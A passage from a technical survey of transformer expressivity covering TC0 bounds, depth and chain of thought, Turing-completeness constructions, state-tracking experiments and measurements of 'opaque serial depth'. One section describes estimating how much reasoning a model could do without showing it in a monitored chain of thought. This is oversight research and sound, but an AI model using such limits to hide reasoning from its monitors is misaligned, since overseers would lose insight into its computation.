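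3. Such a translation turns any problem in $\mathrm{TC}^d$ into the evaluation of a given circuit of depth $O(\log^d n)$. A transformer with $O(\log^d n)$ repetitions can evaluate this circuit level by level.

Merrill and Sabharwal state the result for logspace-uniform circuits, while Svete and colleagues state it for DLOGTIME-uniform ones. For $d \geq 1$ the two classes are the same, because circuits of logarithmic depth can carry out the logspace computation that describes a circuit.

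As $d$ grows, these classes approach NC, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth bounded by some power of $\log n$. The class at $d = 1$ already includes evaluating Boolean formulas and composing permutations of five objects. Unless NC = P, no value of $d$ is enough for P-complete problems such as Horn satisfiability.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that logarithmic depth is enough to recognise every language that a finite automaton can, even without padding. The network combines neighbouring steps in pairs, as parallel implementations of linear recurrent networks do, so composing $n$ permutations of five objects takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. To route the information, the network must compute quotients and remainders at each position, and the paper gives a seven-layer construction that does this for every input length.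 An earlier logarithmic-depth construction by Bingbin Liu and colleagues needed different weights for each length.

Graph connectivity also takes logarithmic depth, because the network can double the length of the paths it can detect in each round. For example, there is a path of at most eight steps from $u$ to $v$ exactly when there are paths of at most four steps from $u$ to some midpoint and from that midpoint to $v$. The construction uses about $n^3$ filler tokens, enough for one per combination of start, midpoint and end.

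The same theorems also give input sizes that a network of fixed depth can handle, since it can contain the repeated layers written out one after another. With 32 layers, as in OLMo 7B, a transformer with suitable weights can recognise a regular language on strings of up to 107 tokens and solve connectivity on graphs with up to 128 vertices. With 80 layers, as in Llama 3.1 70B, the limits rise to about 440,000 tokens and 2.1 billion vertices. Doubling the string length therefore takes four more layers, while doubling the number of vertices takes only two. The theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist for inputs up to these sizes, but a different construction might handle longer inputs with the same depth.

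Extra width is a poor substitute for depth on these problems. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a fixed-depth transformer needs width that grows faster than any polynomial in $n$ to recognise the hard regular languages.

### Feeding the output back

With chain of thought, a model generates intermediate tokens before its answer. It runs one forward pass for each token, and each pass takes the prompt and all tokens generated so far as input. The TC0 bound applies to each pass but not to the whole computation, because $t$ passes form a chain of $t$ dependent steps.

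For example, the model can compose permutations of five objects by writing down the current order after each instruction. Each new token depends only on the previous token and the next instruction, so the model can look it up in a single pass. After $n$ tokens, the model has solved an NC1-complete problem.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) extends this idea from automata to Turing machines, the standard model of a general-purpose computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of states and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each generated token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved.

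To continue, the transformer must determine which symbol is now under the head. It counts a move right as $+1$ and a move left as $-1$, so the average of all moves so far is the head's position divided by the number of steps. The transformer can use this average to find the last step at which the head was in the same position and read the symbol written there.

The search has a complication, because the same position produces different averages at different times. Position 3 appears as 3/10 after ten steps and as 3/20 after twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal remove the difference with layer normalisation. The vectors

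$$\left(\tfrac{3}{10}, \tfrac{1}{10}, -\tfrac{3}{10}, -\tfrac{1}{10}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \left(\tfrac{3}{20}, \tfrac{1}{20}, -\tfrac{3}{20}, -\tfrac{1}{20}\right)$$

point in the same direction, so both become (0.671, 0.224, −0.671, −0.224) when rescaled to length 1. Different positions give different directions, so a hard-attention head can pick out the matching steps.

Let $\mathrm{CoT}(t)$ be the set of languages that log-precision transformers can recognise with $t(n)$ generated tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal prove

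$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{CoT}(t) \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{SPACE}(t + \log n)$$

where TIME and SPACE limit the steps and the memory of a Turing machine. The first inclusion assumes average-hard attention, the generalised layer normalisation and a mask that also hides the current position. The second holds with or without these assumptions. A machine can simulate the transformer by storing only the generated tokens, because it can recompute each forward pass in logarithmic memory.

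The power of the model therefore depends on how many tokens it may generate:

| Generated tokens | Languages recognised |
|---|---|
| none | at most uniform TC0 |
| $O(\log n)$ | at most L |
| $O(n)$ | all regular languages, and nothing that needs more than $O(n)$ memory |
| polynomially many | exactly P |

A transformer that generates polynomially many tokens can solve Horn satisfiability and every other problem in P. It cannot solve problems outside P, because an ordinary program can run polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time.

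Li and colleagues prove a sharper bound for the second row in the non-uniform setting, showing that transformers that generate logarithmically many tokens stay within TC0 at log precision and within AC0 at constant precision. With an alphabet of two symbols and $3 \log_2 n$ steps, for example, there are only $n^3$ possible chains, so a constant-depth circuit can test all of them in parallel, checking whether each token is the one the model would generate next. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

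For longer chains, Li and colleagues relate the number of tokens to the size of a circuit. A constant-precision transformer with vectors of $O(\log n)$ entries can write the value of one gate per token, so $T$ tokens are enough for a circuit with $T$ gates. The five-gate circuit in the first section computes $(x_1 \wedge \neg x_2) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge x_2)$. On the input 10, the model can write 0 and 1 for the two NOT gates, 1 and 0 for the two ANDs, and 1 for the OR:

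```
0 1 1 0 1
```

Constant precision is enough here because the generated tokens store the intermediate results. The position encodings contain the circuit and can differ for each input length, so with polynomially many tokens the transformers can decide every language in P/poly, the non-uniform version of P. Like non-uniform TC0, this class contains undecidable languages.

Filler tokens amount to a chain of thought in which the model can write only blanks. The blanks are known in advance, so the model can process them in parallel, but they cannot carry a result from one pass to the next. If TC0 ≠ P, transformers can solve more problems with polynomially many generated tokens than with polynomially many blanks.

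### Transformers as Turing machines

Several papers prove that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that for every Turing machine, some transformer computes the same function. This is compatible with the TC0 bound. The proofs let the model generate as many tokens as it needs, while the bound covers one pass. Their other assumptions vary. Brösamle and Eckstein compare what different constructions need to simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine, including one from Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*:

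| Construction | Depth | Width | Bits per number | Generated tokens | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | constant | constant | $O(\log t)$ | $O(t)$ | average-hard |
| Li and colleagues | constant | $O(\log t)$ | constant | $O(t \log t)$ | softmax |
| Jiang and colleagues | constant | constant | $O(t)$ | exponential in $t$ | softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | $O(\log t)$ | $O(\log t)$ | $O(\log \log t)$ | $O(t)$ | softmax |

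In every row, the width, the depth or the precision has to grow with the length of the computation.

Jiang and colleagues avoid hard attention by simulating a counter machine, which has no tape and stores everything in a few counters that it can increment, decrement and compare with zero. If each generated token names an instruction, a counter's value is the number of increments minus the number of decrements so far, and averaging attention can compute the sign of that difference. This is enough for Turing-completeness on inputs with a single repeated letter. For arbitrary inputs, the model also needs information about positions relative to the current token, because without it this kind of counting program cannot even recognise palindromes. The construction needs exponentially many tokens because counter machines are very inefficient.

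Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing-complete, even with chain of thought. Their example is arithmetic on inputs of any length. The sum $1 + 1 + \dots + 1$ has a different value for every number of terms, but on long enough inputs the rounded position encodings repeat and small attention weights round to zero, so the model cannot give the correct answer for every number of terms.

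With unlimited precision, Qiao and colleagues argue much as Hahn did for parity. Changing one earlier token shifts the final output of an $L$-layer transformer by at most

$$C\, \frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where $C$ depends only on the transformer. On long inputs, the shift is too small to change an answer that the model gives with a fixed margin of confidence, but in arithmetic a single digit can change the correct result. This does not contradict Jiang and colleagues, whose transformers multiply the attention scores by $\log n$, may use a step function, which jumps at a threshold, and do not have to keep a margin.

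Qiao and colleagues prove that an agent is Turing-complete if it combines a fixed-precision transformer with simple tools and an external memory that can grow. Each forward pass is no more powerful than before, but the system no longer has to keep the whole computation in one ever-longer text.

Brösamle and Eckstein study a related method in which the model regularly writes a summary and continues from it alone. The context then needs to grow only with the Turing machine's memory use, not its running time. In their Sudoku experiments, small models with summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size with an ordinary chain of thought failed once the text grew too long.

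## Models of fixed size on tasks thought to lie outside TC0

The TC0 bound describes how a transformer behaves as its input grows without limit. A deployed model's input cannot grow this way because the model has a maximum context length, and its number of layers and number format are also fixed. This raises the question of whether we can learn anything about such a model from the bound.

### The fixed-size objection

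Suppose a model reads 1,000 tokens, each naming one of the 120 permutations of five objects. A lookup table covering all $120^{1000}$ (about $10^{2079}$) possible inputs has depth 3, so every yes/no question about these lists has a shallow circuit. The theorem guarantees only that some shallow circuit reproduces the transformer, so at this one length it does not show that any of these questions is beyond a transformer.

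The polynomial limit on circuit size doesn't bound the circuit at any single input length, because it restricts only how fast circuits grow with input length. At $n = 1{,}000$, a circuit with $10^{2079}$ gates has $n^{693}$ gates, and a circuit family may use any fixed exponent.

Merrill and Sabharwal accept much of this. They say their negative results are asymptotic and do not rule out practical transformers solving hard problems on fairly short inputs. They leave extending the results to small $n$ for future work.

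That extension would need much stronger lower bounds for TC0 circuits than those known, which are also too weak to prove that log-precision transformers need padding. The proof gives a specific depth and size for the circuit that simulates a given model at a given length. To show that the model must fail on some list of 1,000 permutations, someone would have to prove that every threshold circuit of that depth and size fails on at least one such list.

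But the objection proves too much. By the same reasoning, no computer with finite memory ever does anything sequential, because a large enough table could hold all its answers. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) find it unreasonable to deny that a network reasons serially just because a table could store its full input-output behaviour. Nobody can build a table with $10^{2079}$ entries or fill one by training.

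If TC0 ≠ NC1, the bound implies that no fixed log-precision transformer can compose permutations correctly at every length. Each one must make mistakes at infinitely many lengths, because a circuit family could correct mistakes at finitely many lengths with lookup tables. This matters to anyone who hopes that a model has learned a method it will keep applying to inputs longer than those it was tested on. But the theorem does not determine the length at which mistakes begin, which could be 50 tokens or 50 billion.

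### Composing permutations in pairs

A low-depth algorithm shows how much a fixed number of layers can compute. For example, five objects start in the order ABCDE, and four instructions each swap the objects in two neighbouring places: 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5. Following the instructions one at a time gives BACDE, BCADE, BCDAE and finally BCDEA.

We can get the same result in two rounds by combining the swaps before applying them. The first two swaps together move the first object to third place, turning ABCDE into BCADE. The last two together move the object in third place to fifth. In the first round, we can work out both combinations at the same time, without knowing the order of the objects. In the second round, we combine the two results, which moves the first object to fifth place and gives BCDEA again.

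With eight permutations, the method takes three rounds:

```
input     p1   p2   p3   p4   p5   p6   p7   p8
round 1   p1p2      p3p4      p5p6      p7p8
round 2   p1p2p3p4            p5p6p7p8
round 3   p1p2p3p4p5p6p7p8
```

Each round halves the number of permutations left, so 1,024 permutations take 10 rounds and 1,048,576 take 20. A transformer can do each round easily because attention brings two neighbouring results to the same position, and the feed-forward network looks up their combination in a table with $120 \times 120 = 14{,}400$ entries.

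A hypothetical model with 80 layers that spends four layers on each round has enough depth for 20 rounds, and so for about a million permutations. The limits that Merrill and Sabharwal calculate for existing layer counts, about 107 tokens for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, fit a cost of four layers per round plus five more for the whole computation:

| Permutations | Rounds | Layers |
|---|---|---|
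| 128 | 7 | 33 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 45 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 85 |

A wider network can be shallower if it combines more permutations at once. Combining four at a time halves the number of rounds, but the lookup table grows to $120^4$ entries, about 207 million. To finish 1,024 permutations in two rounds, the network would have to combine 32 at a time, using a table of about $3 \times 10^{66}$ entries. Other circuits might be smaller than a lookup table, but if TC0 ≠ NC1, none can keep both the depth constant and the size polynomial.

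The bound therefore suggests that a network should need more layers as the list of permutations gets longer, though only a few more each time the list doubles in length. Experiments can test this. For composition problems inside TC0, the number of layers can stay constant.

### Training small transformers to track state

State tracking has constant-depth shortcuts for some sets of updates. One example is a counter on a ring of five squares with two instructions, "advance" and "turn round". After "advance, advance, turn round, advance", the counter is one square ahead of its start. A network can compute this position in two layers instead of following the counter square by square. The first layer counts the turns before each "advance" to get the step's direction, which is reversed if the count is odd. The second layer adds the steps, counting reversed ones as negative, and takes the remainder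 modulo five.

The shortcut works because the updates separate into two simpler kinds, reversals and steps around a ring. A group of permutations is *solvable* if it can be broken down in this way until only cyclic pieces remain. The group of all permutations of four objects is solvable, but the group of all permutations of five objects is not.

Bingbin Liu and colleagues studied these shortcuts in 2023. According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), they found that constant-depth shortcuts exist when the group is solvable, and that trained transformers learn shortcuts that work at the training lengths but fail at longer ones. This failure is consistent with the bound for permutations of five objects, where no fixed-depth solution should work at every length. For solvable groups, such a solution can exist, so the bound does not explain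 why the trained models fail at longer lengths.

Comparing networks of different depths is a more direct test because it measures how many layers a network needs for training to succeed at each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to recognise regular languages, including hard ones of the same kind as permutations of five objects. They report that depth proportional to $\log n$ was necessary and sufficient for learning the hard languages, and that the depth at which training succeeded closely matched the depth their theory requires.

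This is the best support for the prediction, because the need for more layers showed up in networks small enough to train many times. But the layers were "necessary" only in the sense that training failed with fewer, which does not prove that no suitable weights exist. Any experiment also covers a finite range of lengths, so the required depth could rise within that range and level off beyond it.

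The same prediction applies to state-space models such as S4 and Mamba, which *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) also places in TC0. They face the same obstacle with permutations of five objects, although their recurrent form might suggest that they carry a state along the text as an ordinary recurrent network does.

### A similar gap with another cause

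*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also compares an easy group with permutations of five objects. The one-layer softmax transformers had no position embeddings and wrote out every intermediate state. The problems consisted of short statements such as "b = −a" and "c = +b", each defining one variable in terms of another, so the model had to find the right statement at each step.

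After training on short problems, the transformers stayed nearly perfect on much longer ones when the updates were rotations of a ring of six. When the updates were permutations of five objects, the transformers generalised only to lengths within a constant factor of the training lengths. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent produces this difference in their setting.

Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to attention. Only one rotation of the ring takes a given value to another given value, whereas 24 of the 120 permutations of five objects take the object in one given place to another given place. With permutations, the irrelevant statements therefore resemble the relevant one more closely and take some of the attention weight from it. The result is not evidence for the TC0 bound, because a model that writes down every state has only an easy lookup to do in each pass, whichever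 group the updates come from, so circuit depth does not explain the gap.

A different training method largely removed the gap. The model solved problems of one length, trained on its own written solutions, and then moved on to problems twice as long. Eight doublings take the length from 4 to 1,024. After several rounds, accuracy on permutations matched accuracy on the ring. A model can therefore do worse on a problem outside TC0 than on one inside it for reasons unrelated to the bound, so a test of the bound also has to vary the number of layers.

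### Large language models that answer at once

If a language model has to give a short answer immediately, almost all its computation happens in one forward pass. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on problems that describe an initial state and then a series of updates. With no updates, nearly all models were almost perfect, so they could parse the wording. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral fell sharply once there were two updates. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o kept acceptable accuracy with more updates, particularly when they wrote out their reasoning.

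Depth is not the obstacle at only two updates. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, which is enough for a string of 107 tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. Even at ten tokens per update, that is about ten updates. With suitable weights, the model could therefore have handled more updates than it did, so its failure reflects what it had learned.

These models are also old. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) ran newer ones, two sizes of Qwen3, on 12 tasks with and without chain of thought:

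| Model | Average accuracy, direct answer | Average accuracy, with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.7% | 86.2% |

Quadrupling the number of parameters raised the average score for direct answers by about 8 percentage points, while written reasoning raised the average by 39 points for the smaller model and 34 for the larger one. The gains from written reasoning varied widely between tasks. On one task, Qwen3-8B scored 0.6% without it and 89.1% with it, while the larger model scored 8.4% without it. On another, Qwen3-8B improved only from 76.8% to 79.2%.

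Long chains were not always necessary. A 7B model trained for these tasks averaged 79.4% with chains of about 1,300 characters, while Qwen3-8B's chains averaged about 14,100. Much of what a general model writes may therefore be checking, repetition or explanation, and chain length is a poor measure of how many serial steps a problem requires.

Questions that link several facts give better control over the number of steps. Redwood Research gives the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that has not memorised the combination must find the age before it can look up the element, so the question takes two steps, or hops.

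In 2024, models had trouble even with two hops. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which they could not have seen together before. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, though they could succeed when one of the two was a real fact. On Redwood Research's newer questions, which use only real facts, later models did better:

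| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The two studies are not directly comparable, because models may store real facts in a more usable form than facts learned in a short fine-tuning run. Redwood Research also found that Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on this task than the older Opus 4. The bound does not explain any of the failures, because combining two or three facts takes a constant number of steps, which a constant-depth circuit can do, and these models have far more than three layers.

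Redwood Research has also tried to express single-pass ability as a length of time. It had models answer easy mathematics problems immediately, then estimated how long a problem must take a person for a model to have a 50% chance of solving it. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, based on a typical contestant in the AIME, an American school competition. Redwood Research says that measured human times would be better.

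Such a figure is also hard to interpret as serial depth. A person does most things one after another, so a problem with many independent parts can take them a long time, whereas a transformer can work on those parts in parallel. Adding 50 pairs of numbers takes a person longer than adding three numbers in a row, but it needs less depth.

### Swapping letters and rooms

Two papers from late 2026 return to permutations, now with large language models. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), each problem gives the model the letters A to D in four boxes and a list of 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 24 swaps, with 300 problems for each number of swaps. The model either writes every step or gives only the final arrangement, which a random guess gets right one time in 24. In another condition, the prompt contains a partial solution with a wrong arrangement, to test whether the model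 continues from that arrangement or works out the right one itself. The paper concludes that larger models follow their written steps more closely.

With four letters, the problem is inside TC0, so even perfect direct answers at every length would not challenge the bound. The paper first tried five boxes without labels, and all the small models got almost every step wrong. The final design added labels and repeated each swap so that the task would test tracking rather than formatting. A careless reader could have mistaken the five-box results for a demonstration of Barrington's theorem.

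*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* chose permutations of five objects because of the TC0 bound. Its documents describe 1,000 events in which rooms are swapped, and ten models could reason in writing before answering. Three models solved all five documents, and five solved at most one. The single-pass theorem does not cover models using chain of thought, so these failures do not follow from it. They show that a model that can write out enough steps may still fail to get a thousand of them right in a row.

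### Serial depth as a number

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculate how many sequential steps a particular model can perform between two written tokens, which they call *opaque serial depth*. They use it to estimate how much reasoning a model could do without showing it in its chain of thought, where people can monitor it.

One way to measure a network's depth is to treat it as a circuit that works on numbers instead of bits. A gate may add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of them, or apply a function such as ReLU to a single number. The depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit between two points that people can read, such as the input and the next token. Adding four numbers has depth 2, because the circuit first adds two pairs and then adds the results.

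For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output has a total depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies ReLU, which takes 4. The output layer multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3.

The same method gives upper bounds for the Gemma 3 models, where $T$ is the number of tokens:

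| Model | Depth at length $T$ | Maximum $T$ | Depth at maximum $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370 + 8 \log_2 T$ | 32,768 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036 + 10 \log_2 T$ | 131,072 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482 + 16 \log_2 T$ | 131,072 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322 + 20 \log_2 T$ | 131,072 | 11,662 |

Doubling the text adds only 20 steps to the depth of the largest model. The depth grows with $T$ because these gates have at most two inputs, so an attention sum over $T$ positions takes about $\log_2 T$ steps. A threshold gate in a TC0 circuit does such a sum in one step. Serial depth is therefore measured as in NC1, and a network with a fixed number of layers has logarithmic depth by this measure.

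Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different circuit. Each gate may compute any function of two 32-bit values, which shortens many calculations, and the whole circuit may have at most $10^{26}$ gates. They get a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B. Its 22 layers with attention over the last 512 tokens have depth 73 each, the four layers that attend to the whole text have 79 each, and choosing the next token adds 32:

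$$22 \cdot 73 + 4 \cdot 79 + 32 = 1{,}954$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model is more than twice as high. Neither number is the exact minimum, since finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is very hard. Depths are comparable only when they are calculated by the same rules.

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ entries and $S$ tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

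$$L \cdot \big( 4 \lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17 \big)$$

With 80 layers, $d = 8{,}192$ and 1,024 tokens, this is 6,320. With 131,072 tokens it is 6,880, an increase of 9% for a text 128 times as long.

### What the depth figures exclude

Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow any circuit whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this condition doesn't constrain a single network, because "polynomial" describes a growing family. The limit of $10^{26}$ gates answers this objection in practice, since it rules out large tables even for a single network. A table for composing 12 permutations of five objects has about $9 \times 10^{24}$ entries and fits within the limit, but a table for 13 has about $10^{27}$ and does not.

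The limit does not make composing permutations hard, however. Seven bits can identify one of 120 permutations, so a single gate with two 32-bit inputs can compose two of them. Repeatedly composing neighbouring pairs then reduces a million permutations to one at depth 20. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of up to 1,954, about a hundred times what the task needs by this measure.

The model cannot use all 1,954 steps of its depth freely, because each layer's 73 steps go to multiplying by fixed matrices, comparing queries with keys, and averaging. If one round of pairing takes four layers, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, that round requires nearly 300 steps. The depth therefore limits what the model could compute with any weights, but a trained model may take far fewer logical steps in one pass.

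Some serial depth contributes almost nothing to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers. Each procedure adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200, but reads only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Removing these procedures shortens the longest path by 25%. Sheffield and colleagues regard the resulting high score as a flaw in their definition of serial depth.

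Depth has changed slowly in standard transformers. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-source model that reasons in written text has a depth above 17,000. They report that depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those a model uses for each token), so it doubles when active parameters increase sixteenfold. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, most of the progress since GPT-4 on tasks with many steps came from written reasoning and from better use of the available depth.

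Other architectures could change this quickly. If a model feeds its internal vectors back to its first layer without turning them into text, each step adds the depth of a full pass, so 1,000 steps multiply the depth by 1,000. Text diffusion models, which revise a block of text over several rounds, are harder to classify. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates a depth of 21,235 for the ordinary model Gemma 4 26B A4B at 256,000 tokens. For DiffusionGemma, the corresponding diffusion model, it calculates 23,571 if people can interpret what passes between rounds and 608,016 if they cannot.

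These calculations give only an upper bound on the network's depth. Proving that a given model cannot perform a given task would also require a lower bound on the depth the task needs. Complexity theorists believe that many problems have no shallow circuits of reasonable size, but they cannot prove this for the problems of interest here, just as they cannot prove that TC0 and NC1 differ.

### What would count against the bound's relevance

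The clearest counterexample would be a transformer with few layers that composes permutations of five objects in a single pass and stays accurate on lists far longer than those it was trained on. If an 8-layer network were still accurate on a million permutations, that would suggest either that TC0 = NC1 or that a much better shortcut exists for all practical lengths. In the experiments above, trained shortcuts fail on longer inputs, and training needs more layers as the length grows. These results are only moderate evidence for the bound, because training also misses solutions that exist.

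Models have repeatedly failed long before running out of depth. Llama 3 8B lost accuracy after two updates, and Gemini 3 Pro answered only about a third of three-hop questions. Such failures make the TC0 bound less relevant without contradicting it, because the bound does not explain them. Depth could still become the limiting factor for small models on long inputs.

Some authors nevertheless use the theory to explain benchmark scores. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 29.2% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. This was the highest score when the paper was written, and the paper attributes such low scores to the intrinsic difficulty of discrete reasoning. But a theorem about a single pass does not apply to these scores if the models write out their reasoning before answering.

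*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, makes the stronger claim that the number of layers and the width of the vectors set a ceiling on reasoning depth that training cannot raise. It puts this ceiling between 19 and 31 steps for 12 architectures. If each event in the room-swap documents counts as a step, three models completed more than 30 times that many with written reasoning. The thesis also uses multi-digit addition to illustrate the decline in accuracy, but even AC0 circuits can do this task, so the TC0 bound would not explain a decline there.

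A fairer test would give the same model the four-letter swaps and a matching five-letter version, and vary both the number of swaps and the number of layers. Only the five-letter version should need more layers as the list grows. The longest lists in the existing experiment have 24 swaps. Pairing takes five rounds at that length, so about 25 layers would be enough for either version by the known construction.

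## Tasks inside TC0 that trained transformers still fail

The TC0 theorem limits what a fixed-depth transformer can compute, but it doesn't imply that a transformer will succeed on any given problem in TC0. Svete and colleagues conjecture that some problems in TC0 are too hard for any unpadded transformer. Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them, or it may find weights that work only at the input lengths in the training data.

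Multi-digit addition is in AC0, and padded log-precision transformers can express it, so when trained transformers fail at addition, the failure needs an explanation other than limited expressive power. Researchers sometimes blur this distinction. Yuan and colleagues, for example, write that transformers with fixed depth, finite precision and no intermediate output cannot compute multi-digit addition.

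### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, turned seven theories into predictions of "easy" or "hard" for the same 19 tasks and then trained transformers on them. Two of the theories are AC0 and TC0. The others are:

- **Star-free languages:** the regular languages that require no counting in cycles, such as odd and even. They match masked unique-hard attention.
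- **C-RASP:** a small programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts.
- **MPC (massively parallel computation):** a model in which many machines with little memory exchange messages for a constant number of rounds.
- **BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle):** a limit on how much information the end of a text can take from its beginning.
- **Sensitivity:** a measure of how often changing one input bit changes the answer. This is the only one of the seven theories about learning, and it covers only yes/no functions of random bits.

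The tasks include majority, parity, looking up a symbol by its position, binary addition, bracket matching and questions about graphs. In the main experiment, the models had four layers, 256 entries per vector and rotary position encodings, which mark positions by rotating the queries and keys. Each model was trained and tested on a single input size between 8 and 256, with up to 65,536 examples and a fixed 2,048 training steps. A task counted as easy if at least one run at size 256 got 90% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy.

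A second experiment trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. It covered 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, and again required only one successful run.

| Theory | "Easy" predictions that held | "Hard" predictions that held | Total | Total for longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 6 of 8 | 9 of 11 | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 |
| AC0 | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
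| TC0 | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| C-RASP | 6 of 7 | 10 of 12 | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 |
| MPC | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | 5 of 8 | 1 of 1 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

The transformers learned eight of the 19 tasks in the main experiment. Predictions based on TC0 were right for 10 tasks, while predicting failure every time would have been right for 11. This doesn't count against the theorem, because "easy" here means only that the theorem does not rule out the task. The theorem supports only the two "hard" predictions, that the models would fail to determine whether a path connects two points in a directed or an undirected graph. Both held, but the models already failed on graphs with eight nodes, and the theorem is about growing inputs, so it does not predict failure at such a small size.

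Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were correct, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. Altabaa and colleagues explain that an "easy" prediction often rests on a loose upper bound or on a construction with hand-picked weights, which training may never find. They also warn that a theory can correctly predict that a task is "hard" but give the wrong reason.

Five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were tested on most of the same tasks with reasoning turned off. For 15 of the 17 tasks, no model solved inputs of size 128. At least one model solved the other two, which were checking whether all bits are 1 and checking whether a list of edges contains a given edge. The models failed at majority and at looking up a symbol by position, both of which the small transformers learned. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most tasks up to size 128. A theory of the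 architecture alone cannot explain these differences, since language models also differ in their tokens and training.

### Chains of lookups and nested brackets

In *k-hop induction*, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol, moves to the symbol just after it, and repeats this $k$ times. In the string `b d a b c a`, the model starts at the final `a`. The previous `a` is at position 3, so the first hop leads to the `b` at position 4. The previous `b` is at position 1, so the second hop leads to `d`.

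For any fixed $k$, the task is in AC0, and a transformer can do it by stacking copies of the attention circuit for a single hop. The small transformers learned one hop at every size. Five of the 27 combinations also generalised from inputs of at most 32 symbols to 256. The transformers learned two hops only at size 8 and never learned three. Since a transformer can express these longer chains, Altabaa and colleagues class the failures as failures of learning.

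Bracket matching shows how much the position encoding matters. With one type of bracket and no limit on nesting depth, the models in the main experiment succeeded only up to 64 pairs, even when they trained directly on longer strings. The second experiment used a smaller model with no position encoding, only a marker at the start of the text. In one run out of five, it trained on strings of up to 32 pairs and handled 256, so a lack of expressive power in models of this size cannot explain the failure at 256 pairs. With two types of bracket, no model generalised to 256 pairs.

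No position encoding was best for every task. Relative encodings, which represent the distance between two tokens, worked for one-hop induction, while sinusoidal encodings worked for symbol lookup among the first 20 positions. None of the seven theories explains how these choices affect training.

Different training largely removed the failure on one task. The small transformers could not learn to check whether a graph contains a given edge when they were trained only on the final answer. They learned it at every size except 128 when training also included a label after each edge in the list, marking whether it was the right one. This version also put the question before the list instead of after it, so the improvement could come from the labels, the new order, or both.

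### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is in TC0, and Chiang and Cholak's softmax construction shows that a transformer can express it. Yet Altabaa and colleagues' models could not fit their training data. On eight-bit strings with the largest training set, the models got between 49.7% and 59.1% of a sample of training examples right. There are only 256 such strings, and each appeared about 2,000 times on average during training.

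At this size, the fraction of 1s has only nine possible values, and a small feed-forward network can map each to the right answer, so limited expressive power does not explain the failure.

Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin give an explanation based on sensitivity in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). The average sensitivity of a yes/no function $f$ is the number of input bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$:

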